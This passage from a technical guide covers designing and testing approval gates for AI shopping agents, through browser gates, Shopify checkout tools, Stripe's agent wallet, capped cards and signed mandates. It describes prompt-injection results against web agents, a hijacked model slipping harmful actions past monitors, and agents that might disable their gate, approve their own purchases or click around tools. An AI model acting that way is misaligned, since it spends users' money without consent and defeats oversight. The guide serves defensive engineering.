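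### A gate the agent can change

CELLMATE assumes that the agent acts only inside web pages and can't change browser settings, open local files or use developer tools. An agent that controls the whole desktop doesn't meet that assumption. It might disable the gate even without an attacker, for instance while trying to fix a checkout page that has stopped responding. The symptoms are a settings change that no person made, or a gate log that ends while the agent is still working.

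The gate should run under a separate account on the computer, or on another machine, with its rules and spending counters where the agent can't write to them. The user should have to approve any change to the rules on a device the agent doesn't control. Before each step, the agent's program should confirm that the gate is running, and stop if it isn't.

If the gate is built with Playwright, its routes belong to the same program that drives the browser, so other code in that program can remove them. If the model writes code, that code should run in a separate process that can't control the browser directly.

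### Approved orders for the wrong item

Suppose the shop sells the coffee maker in a 120-volt and a 230-volt version, both for $46.00. The agent picks the 230-volt one for a kitchen in Chicago. The order is from the right shop and totals $54.67, and the user approves it without noticing the voltage. The gate has worked as designed and its log contains no error, so the mistake shows up as a returned parcel.

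Stricter permissions wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the user had permitted the purchase. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully hijacked model got at least one harmful action past the strictest monitor in 23% of episodes. The task allowed these actions, such as sending a permitted recipient an email with a phishing link in the text. The researchers conclude that more checks on an action's details would not reduce this figure.

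Better information before the purchase helps. Besides model and size, the approval screen can show other details that often cause returns, such as voltage and compatibility. The gate's developer should also track returns, because they are the only record of this failure.

### False blocks and the off switch

A false block delays the user by a few minutes, but after several the user may switch the gate off. Someone who makes four purchases a month makes 48 a year. If the gate has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking each one, the chance of at least one false block in the year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. With a 1% chance per purchase, it is 38%.

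A gate can block the wrong request if its pattern is too loose. A Chrome rule that matches any address containing "checkout" can also match a request to an analytics company, because that address may include the page the visitor came from. If the shop's page waits for that request, the purchase may fail. The rule should specify the shop's domain, the path and the method.

The user also needs a way to finish the purchase without disabling the gate. The refusal message should show the rule that stopped the order and offer to open the basket in an ordinary tab, where the user can buy the coffee maker by hand. If the gate must have an off switch, the switch should apply to one shop, expire after an hour, and pause the agent at that shop so that only the user can buy. Agent orders that continue after approvals stop are a sign that someone has switched the gate off permanently.

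### A test plan

A test of the gate should not depend on whether an attack on the model succeeds. Meng and colleagues repeated the attacks in WASP, a published collection of prompt injections against web agents. The attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% on the other models. At 7%, a hundred attacks would produce about seven harmful requests. A gate that missed half of those would let through three or four, but 96% of the attacks would still be recorded as failures.

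The tester should replace the model with a script that goes straight to the order, so that every trial tests the gate. Meng and colleagues used the same method for their 12 attacks on GitLab. The script should cover each route from the recorded checkouts, including "Buy now", the express button, pop-ups and a second tab.

#### Count orders at the shop

Test results should come from the shop's server, because the other records can be wrong. An agent may report a purchase that the gate stopped. The browser's log may list one order twice if a service worker relayed it. A blocked request may still have reached the shop, because Chrome can apply rules that depend on the reply's headers only after it receives the reply. The page then gets an error although the server already has the order.

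For most trials, the tester can run a copy of shop software such as WooCommerce and read its database. Each trial should include a random code, for instance in the order notes, so that the tester can match each order to its trial. Hossen's server identified webhook registrations similarly, by a random string in the address. At a real shop, the tester has to rely on the account's order history and the card statement, and should wait long enough for a delayed order to appear.

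Each test run also needs its own records. Irshad and colleagues had to discard an early run because two test programs shared a network port, which mixed their results.

#### Authorised purchases and near misses

A gate that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. Hossen therefore recommends including tasks that authorise the action, as well as near misses, in which one detail differs from what the user authorised. For a purchase gate, the script first obtains approval for the $54.67 coffee maker. It then changes one detail and sends the order:

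| Detail | Near miss |
|---|---|
| Item | The 230-volt version at the same price |
| Quantity | Two machines, with a discount that keeps the total at $54.67 |
| Seller | The same product from another seller on the marketplace |
| Total | $54.68, because delivery has gone up by a cent |
| Address | The user's previous home |
| Payment | Another saved card |
| Renewal | The free coffee trial, with the total still $54.67 |
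| Time | The approved order, sent after the approval has expired |
| Number of orders | The approved order, sent twice |

The unchanged order should produce exactly one purchase. After a near miss, the gate should either refuse the order or ask for approval again before sending it. A small program can act as the approver, approving the first screen and refusing any others. The shop's records should then show one purchase for the repeated order and none for the other near misses.

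The script should also send the same details in different forms, such as an amount in dollars and in cents. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a naive check and a stricter one each let through 15% of attacks in a fixed set, so that test gave no reason to prefer the stricter one. But when a persistent attacker could vary the details over as many as 25 attempts, the naive check failed in 85% of campaigns and the stricter one in 31%.

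Some trials should break the gate on purpose. The tester can stop the gate's process while it holds an order, restart the browser, or disconnect the approver's phone. None of these should result in a purchase.

#### Add the real agent, and repeat

A script can't show whether the agent copes with a refusal or finishes legitimate purchases, so the tester should also run the real agent. Agents may try again after a refusal, as some of Hossen's did, so the test should record attempts as well as completed orders.

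The tester needs to repeat the whole plan whenever the shop, the browser or the gate changes. Shops rarely announce changes, so the tester should also run a shorter version on a schedule. Updating the gate can also cause failures, because a new version of a Chrome extension starts without the old version's session rules.

### Four measures

Irshad and colleagues define four measures that also suit a purchase gate. In the formulas below, an attack trial is one in which the script or agent tries to place an order nobody approved, and near misses count as attack trials. The example assumes 70 attack trials and 40 authorised ones.

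| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Attack trials with an unapproved order ÷ all attack trials | 0 ÷ 70 = 0% |
| Task completion | Authorised trials with exactly the right order ÷ all authorised trials | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% |
| False-block rate | Authorised trials that failed after the gate refused an order ÷ all authorised trials | 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5% |
| Approvals per task | Approval screens in authorised trials ÷ all authorised trials | 44 ÷ 40 = 1.1 |

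In the example, four authorised trials failed, but only three count as false blocks because in the fourth the item had sold out. Under this definition, a trial counts as a success if the gate wrongly refuses an order and the agent succeeds on the second attempt. A tester who wants to know how irritating the gate is should report those refusals separately.

Attack success doesn't measure the size of the loss, so a $4.67 overcharge counts the same as a $500 order. Aljumaily and colleagues instead score the harm in each episode from 0 to 10. For purchases, the tester can add up the money lost.

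The tester also has to decide in advance which trials to exclude. Hossen left out 16 of 93 webhook attempts because the browser failed to start, and Irshad and colleagues left out trials in which the model returned no action. Both exclusions are reasonable because nothing in those trials reached the gate. But a trial in which the gate crashed has to count, since a crash can let an order through.

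### What a clean result proves

As with ChatGPT agent's confirmation test, the number of trials limits what a perfect score can show. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* independent trials would all succeed only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
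| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A gate with no failures in 70 trials could therefore still miss one order in 24. That bound is one-sided. Hossen reports two-sided intervals, which put half of the 5% at each end and raise the upper limit for 70 trials to 5.1%. For false blocks, the same arithmetic gives a two-sided interval of about 2% to 20% if the gate wrongly blocks 3 of 40 authorised purchases, as in the example.

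If one of the 70 trials fails, the developer will fix the gate and test it again. The count then has to restart from zero, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the gate.

#### Whether the trials are independent

Repeating a test reveals little about deterministic code. Hossen's 70 gated runs used two scenarios, each with one planted note. The agent's behavior varied slightly between runs, but the gate made nearly the same comparison each time, so Hossen describes the intervals as covering variation between runs on one fixed set of pages. Repetition is more useful for finding failures that depend on timing, such as a total that changes just before the order goes out.

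Suppose a tester places ten orders at each of seven shops and the gate catches all 70. If the gate had no rule for one shop's order requests, it would probably have missed all ten orders there. The test therefore provides only seven trials for estimating the share of shops where the gate fails, and the upper bound on that share is 35%.

#### Why test pages are not a random sample of shops

Even the 35% holds only if the tester drew the seven shops at random from those the agent will visit. Testers usually choose shops that are popular or easy to automate. These are often the shops whose checkouts the developer recorded to write the rules, so the gate is bound to do well there. Pages that researchers build themselves are simpler still. In Hossen's experiment, the action had only one route to the server, and the gate covered it.

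Small differences between pages can greatly change the result. On one version of Hossen's pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the stranger's access in 10 of 10 runs. When a less direct note in small print replaced the original, the model approved access in 4 of 10. That result concerns the model, but a gate that reads a total from the fourth line of a table is just as sensitive to a shop's layout.

For a better sample, the tester picks shops at random from a list of those where users have actually sent their agents, and doesn't tell whoever writes the gate's rules which shops were picked. If the gate works at all 59 shops in a sample, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails at no more than 5% of the shops on the list, at least until their checkouts change. The figure doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can look for a shop where the gate fails and send every agent there.

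## Approval at the shop and in the payment system

After an order gets past the browser gate, the shop must still accept it and the card's issuer, usually a bank, must still approve the payment. Either can refuse, even if the agent has switched off the gate or used an order request that nobody recorded. They can also check the amount the shop charges, whereas the gate reads the total in advance and can't stop the shop from changing it.

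The shop knows the items, the delivery charge and the total, so it could refuse any order that differs from the approved one. The card issuer usually receives the amount and the merchant's details but no list of items. A card capped at $50 would decline the $54.67 order even if every check in the browser had failed, but it would allow a $49 purchase of the wrong item.

### Shopify's checkout tools

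WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page offer agents a list of named tools. The agent calls a tool with structured inputs instead of looking for the right button in a screenshot. Chrome opened a public trial in June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Shopify, whose software runs online stores, added tools for products and baskets in August. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that Shopify extended these tools to the checkout on 28 September, and merchants did not have to turn anything on.

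If the coffee maker's shop used Shopify, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent calls `create_cart` to put the coffee maker in an empty basket, then `proceed_to_checkout`.
2. The checkout page offers its own tools, so the agent fetches the list again.
3. The agent calls `update_checkout` to enter the address and choose delivery.
4. It calls `get_checkout` and reads the total of $54.67.
5. It shows the user the order and asks for permission.
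6. It calls `complete_checkout`, which places the order.
7. On the thank-you page, `get_checkout` returns the receipt.

Shopify's code enforces some limits on these tools. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* explains that `update_checkout` ignores changes to the items, so the agent can't use it to add the descaling kit at the last moment. McSaveney reports that the tools also don't accept a new card number. The agent can use a card saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's payment wallet, or the user can choose a payment method on the page. The user has to complete any extra authentication the bank asks for.

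The agent is responsible for step 5. Shopify tells developers to "show the buyer the current order and total" and get permission before placing the order. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* says that `complete_checkout` places the order after the buyer confirms it, but mentions no proof of confirmation that the agent must supply. An agent that skipped asking for permission could therefore probably place an order with a saved card, although what each tool can do depends on the page, the session and the state of the checkout. A developer should try this on a test store before relying on Shopify to prevent it.

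| Safeguard | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The tools can't change the items at checkout | Shopify's code |
| The tools can't enter a new card | Shopify's code |
| The user completes the bank's authentication | The bank and the checkout page |
| The user approves the order and total | The agent |
| The agent uses the tools and doesn't click around them | The agent |

The last row weakens the first two because a browser agent can still click and type. Shopify tells agents not to work around a tool by operating the page's controls, but an agent that follows planted text may ignore that instruction.

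Shopify also offers Shop MCP, a service that agents can use without a browser. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* reports that it launched on 13 October 2026 and that an order can't go through until the shopper approves the amount and payment method. The strength of that safeguard depends on whether the shopper has signed in. According to Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent*, a shopper who hasn't signed in reviews the order and pays on the merchant's page, so the agent can't skip that step. For a signed-in shopper, the agent completes the checkout after the shopper confirms the total and picks a payment method.

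The underlying standard allows an agent to complete a purchase without asking the buyer. In the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*, the status "ready_for_complete" means that the agent's platform can finalise the order programmatically. The status "requires_escalation" sends the buyer to the shop's page, for instance because the shop needs the buyer's input. A shop that wants a person to approve every agent's order could always return "requires_escalation".

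### When the agent orders with a tool call

`complete_checkout` places an order without a click, so a gate that watches for clicks on the final button will miss it. A gate that holds requests should still catch the order, since the tool runs in the checkout page and has to contact the shop to place it. But the tools may send a different request from the one the button sends, so the developer needs to record a test checkout made with them.

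Agent developers have good reason to switch to the tools. Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) reports a benchmark in which an agent using them took 10.3 seconds per checkout, compared with 27.4 seconds for browser automation, and cost 58% less. The agent with the tools completed all 60 attempts, and browser automation completed 56. Shopify ran the test itself, and the difference in completions could be chance, but the gain in speed is large.

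Tool calls also simplify part of the gate. The agent's program can hold the call to `complete_checkout`, call `get_checkout` itself, and show the approver the total the shop returns. The same rule works at every Shopify store that offers the tools, so the developer doesn't need to find the total on each store's page.

A tool's name is no more reliable than a button's label, since an order tool on another website could be named `save_draft`. The gate should rely on a tool's name only at checkouts the developer has tested, match the tool's web address as well as its name, and keep holding order requests as a second check.

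If the shopper has changed the basket since the agent last read it, Shopify's `update_cart` changes nothing and returns the current basket. The description of `complete_checkout` lists no such check, so the gate still needs to re-check the basket before it releases the call.

The browser returns an empty result if the page changes before the tool's response arrives, which can easily happen when a checkout moves to its thank-you page. After an empty result, the gate should call `get_checkout` to look for a receipt before it allows another attempt.

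A browser gate can't hold an order that never passes through the browser. Shopify recommends Checkout MCP for agents that aren't already working in the buyer's browser. With Checkout MCP, the agent's own server sends the tool calls to the shop, so the developer has to put the gate on that server, in front of `complete_checkout`.

### Stripe's wallet for agents

Stripe, a payment company, requires approval before an agent can pay. Its wallet, Link, stores a user's cards and bank accounts. To buy something, an agent must request a payment credential from Link. According to Hill in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the user must review each request before the agent receives a credential.

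Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the process. For the coffee maker, it would work as follows:

1. The agent creates a spend request for $54.67, with the shop's name and address and a description of the purchase.
2. Link asks the user to approve it, on its website or in its mobile app. The user has 30 minutes to answer.
3. If the user approves, Link issues a one-time card number. If the user declines or doesn't answer, it issues nothing.
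4. The agent's program enters the card number at the checkout, and the shop charges it.

Code enforces the approval here, so an agent has no card to pay with if it forgets to ask or obeys a product review that tells it not to. Nous Research, which makes the agent Hermes, states in its *Stripe Link CLI Skill* that Hermes can't approve its own purchases.

That depends partly on where the user approves. Link returns the address of the approval page to the agent, which is supposed to pass it on to the user. If the user is signed in to Link in the agent's browser, the agent may be able to open that page and approve the purchase itself. Users should therefore approve in the mobile app and stay signed out of Link in the agent's browser.

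Link ties the credential to the amount the user approved. If the shop tries to charge more, the agent has to create a new request for the correct amount. If the agent learns the full price before it pays, it can raise the amount on the existing request, but the user has to approve again. Stripe expects this because some checkouts don't reveal shipping or tax until the buyer has entered a card. An agent that asked for $46.00 at such a shop would need the user's approval again if the total came to $54.67.

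The description is less dependable because the agent writes the explanation that the user reads and can also supply the list of items. The explanation must be at least 100 characters long, but an agent that has confused a coffee grinder with a coffee maker will still describe the grinder as a coffee maker, and the user may approve the purchase. For a one-time card, the agent also supplies the seller's name. At checkouts that use Stripe's own payment form, the agent can request a Link Pay Token instead of a card, and Link then identifies the seller itself.

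The wallet is available to customers in the United States and Canada, though the shop can be elsewhere. Stripe plans to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent may pay without asking, according to Hill. If users allow such payments, the wallet will enforce the limits but no longer require a person to approve every purchase.

### What a capped card stops

A user can limit an agent's spending without an agent wallet by giving it a virtual card, which is an extra card number linked to an existing account. Some banks and card companies issue these cards and let the customer set a maximum. In the table, the user has given the agent a virtual card with a $50 limit. The last two rows are charges that follow a successful order on the same card.

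| Charge | Card with a $50 limit on each charge | Single-use card with a $50 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker with delivery, $54.67 | Declined | Declined |
| Coffee maker with free pickup, $49.68 | Paid | Paid |
| Wrong item, $49.00 | Paid | Paid |
| Second coffee maker, $49.00 | Paid | Declined |
| Coffee subscription a month later, $12.00 | Paid | Declined |

If a browser gate misses the renewal terms of the free coffee trial, a single-use card makes the $12 charge fail, but the user may still owe the money because a failed payment doesn't necessarily cancel a subscription. Single-use cards can also block legitimate charges. A shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge for each one separately, and the second charge would fail.

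A card limit also blocks a purchase without giving the user a chance to approve it. A user willing to pay another $4.67 finds out only that the payment failed, and has to raise the limit or buy the machine by hand. The agent must also have no other way to pay, because it may try another card if the first is declined.

### Signed mandates

The issuer of a capped card knows the spending limit but not what the user wanted to buy. A signed mandate is meant to supply that information. It is a digital record of what the user authorised, with a cryptographic signature that stops matching if anyone changes a detail.

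Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. A user who is present signs the finished basket, including the items and the total, by approving it. If the user is absent, the agent works from conditions the user signed in advance, such as "a coffee maker for at most $50". AP2 also includes a mandate that shows the payment network and the issuer that an agent took part.

Mastercard followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, a specification it developed with Google. It links the cardholder's identity, the instructions given to the agent and the resulting purchase in one signed record. Each party sees only the parts it needs, so the shop can check the items without seeing everything the issuer sees. In a dispute, the record can help show whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

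For the coffee maker, a mandate over the basket would guard against a price change after approval, which a browser gate can't do. If the delivery charge rose after the user signed for $54.67, the shop's new total would no longer match the signed one, and a shop or issuer that checked could refuse the payment. A mandate signed in advance is looser. It would exclude the $54.67 order but allow any coffee maker for $49, including one with the wrong voltage.

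A signature doesn't protect the user if the approval screen left out the monthly renewal. The signing key also has to be stored where the agent can't use it, such as on a phone that requires a fingerprint, or the agent could sign for itself.

Both systems depend on adoption, so a user who sends an agent to an ordinary WooCommerce shop can't assume that anyone will check a mandate.

### Europe's rule on amount and payee

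European rules on strong customer authentication require a payer to provide two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the rules also tie the authentication to the amount and payee. If a user authenticates a payment of €49.68 for a coffee maker with free pickup, and the agent then switches to delivery, raising the total to €54.67, the authentication code doesn't cover the new amount.

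The bank performs this check, so the agent can't skip it. But an agent that can read the user's text messages may be able to complete the check by entering a texted code. Approval in a banking app, with a fingerprint, is safer.

Many purchases never reach this step, because the rules let banks and other payment providers skip authentication in several cases:

- **Small payments.** Payments of up to €30 can be exempt, until the customer has made five in a row or spent €100 since last authenticating, depending on which limit the provider uses.
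- **Low-risk payments.** Providers with low fraud rates can exempt larger payments that their own analysis rates as low risk. For cards, the ceiling is €100 if the provider's fraud rate is at most 0.13%, and €500 if it is at most 0.01%.
- **Trusted payees.** Customers can add a shop to a list at their bank and then pay it without authenticating.
- **Repeated payments.** After the first payment in a series for the same amount to the same payee, the later ones can be exempt.

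A €54.67 coffee maker is too expensive for the first exemption but could easily fall under the second. The user doesn't control whether that exemption is used and usually doesn't learn of it in advance. Fraud analysis is also poor at catching an agent's mistakes, because an order from the user's own browser to the user's own address looks normal. The rule adds a useful barrier when it applies, but a developer can't count on it for any given order. The United States has no equivalent general requirement.

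### Saved cards and blocked agents

A capped card protects the user only if the agent pays with it. Fowler's egg order went through on a card he had saved at Instacart, and an agent wallet would not have prevented it while that card was still saved there. A user who sets up a capped card therefore also needs to remove other cards from the shops the agent can reach and from the browser's autofill.

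Shop-side tools also have large gaps in coverage. WebMCP works only in Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome. Shopify doesn't offer its checkout tools for business-to-business orders, for checkouts embedded in other pages or apps, or for orders that include another shop's goods. Plans also change quickly. Six months after OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, Shopify told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that ChatGPT users would check out on the merchant's own site, in a browser tab or a browser inside the app. Ordinary checkout pages are therefore likely to remain common, which affects which checks are worth building.

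Some shops refuse agents altogether. On 21 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, McSaveney reports. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Shopify announced a partnership with Muse the same day. Shopify's public position had been stricter in July 2025, when PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents* reported a notice in the code of Shopify stores that prohibited any automated process that "completes payment without a final review step".

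A shop can also block an agent by accident. Walmart wanted orders from Muse, but its check that visitors are human blocked the agent. Stripe evidently expects such failures, since its form for reporting a failed purchase includes categories for CAPTCHAs, firewalls and login pages.

A blocked agent can't place an unwanted order, so the user loses convenience but no money. But developers may respond by disguising their agents as people, and a shop that can't recognise an agent can't ask for extra approval or apply a lower limit. Shopify asks agents to sign their browser requests with Web Bot Auth, which lets a website verify which agent is visiting, and gives more access to agents that identify themselves.

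### Whether to approve twice

A user with both a browser gate and Stripe's wallet would normally approve the coffee maker purchase twice, once when the agent asks for a card and again when it presses the final button. If the second approval takes 30 seconds, someone who makes four purchases a month spends 24 minutes a year on it. An office that places 200 orders a day would spend 100 minutes daily on it.

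The benefit of a second approval is harder to estimate. In Yan's study, 35% of the people asked about every action approved the unrequested travel insurance. The same person, shown much the same facts a few minutes later, will probably give the same answer. The chance of missing the same bad purchase twice is therefore likely to be closer to 35% than to the 12% (0.35²) expected if the two approvals were independent. The second question may also do harm if people start to treat the first as a formality.

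Two checks are more useful when they examine different things. The simplest arrangement combines a browser gate, where the user approves the order, with a capped card that requires no second approval. The card limits the loss if an order bypasses the gate. Its cap should match the user's ceiling, $75 in the earlier example, rather than the $50 target. With a $50 cap, the card would decline the $54.67 order after the user had approved it.

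A developer could also combine the gate's question with the wallet's. The gate, and not the agent, would have access to Link:

1. When the agent has chosen delivery, the gate reads the basket and creates the spend request, with the items and the $54.67 total taken from the shop.
2. The user approves in Link's mobile app.
3. The gate's code enters the one-time card at the checkout, without showing the number to the model.
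4. The agent presses the final button. The gate holds the order and reads the basket again.
5. If the basket still matches the approved request, the gate releases the order without a second question. If it doesn't, the gate refuses the order and starts again.

This fixes the main weakness of Stripe's approval screen, since the agent no longer writes what the user reads. The gate should also cancel the spend request when it times out. Otherwise, if the gate times out after ten minutes but the user has 30 minutes to approve, a late approval would create a working card for an order that no longer exists.
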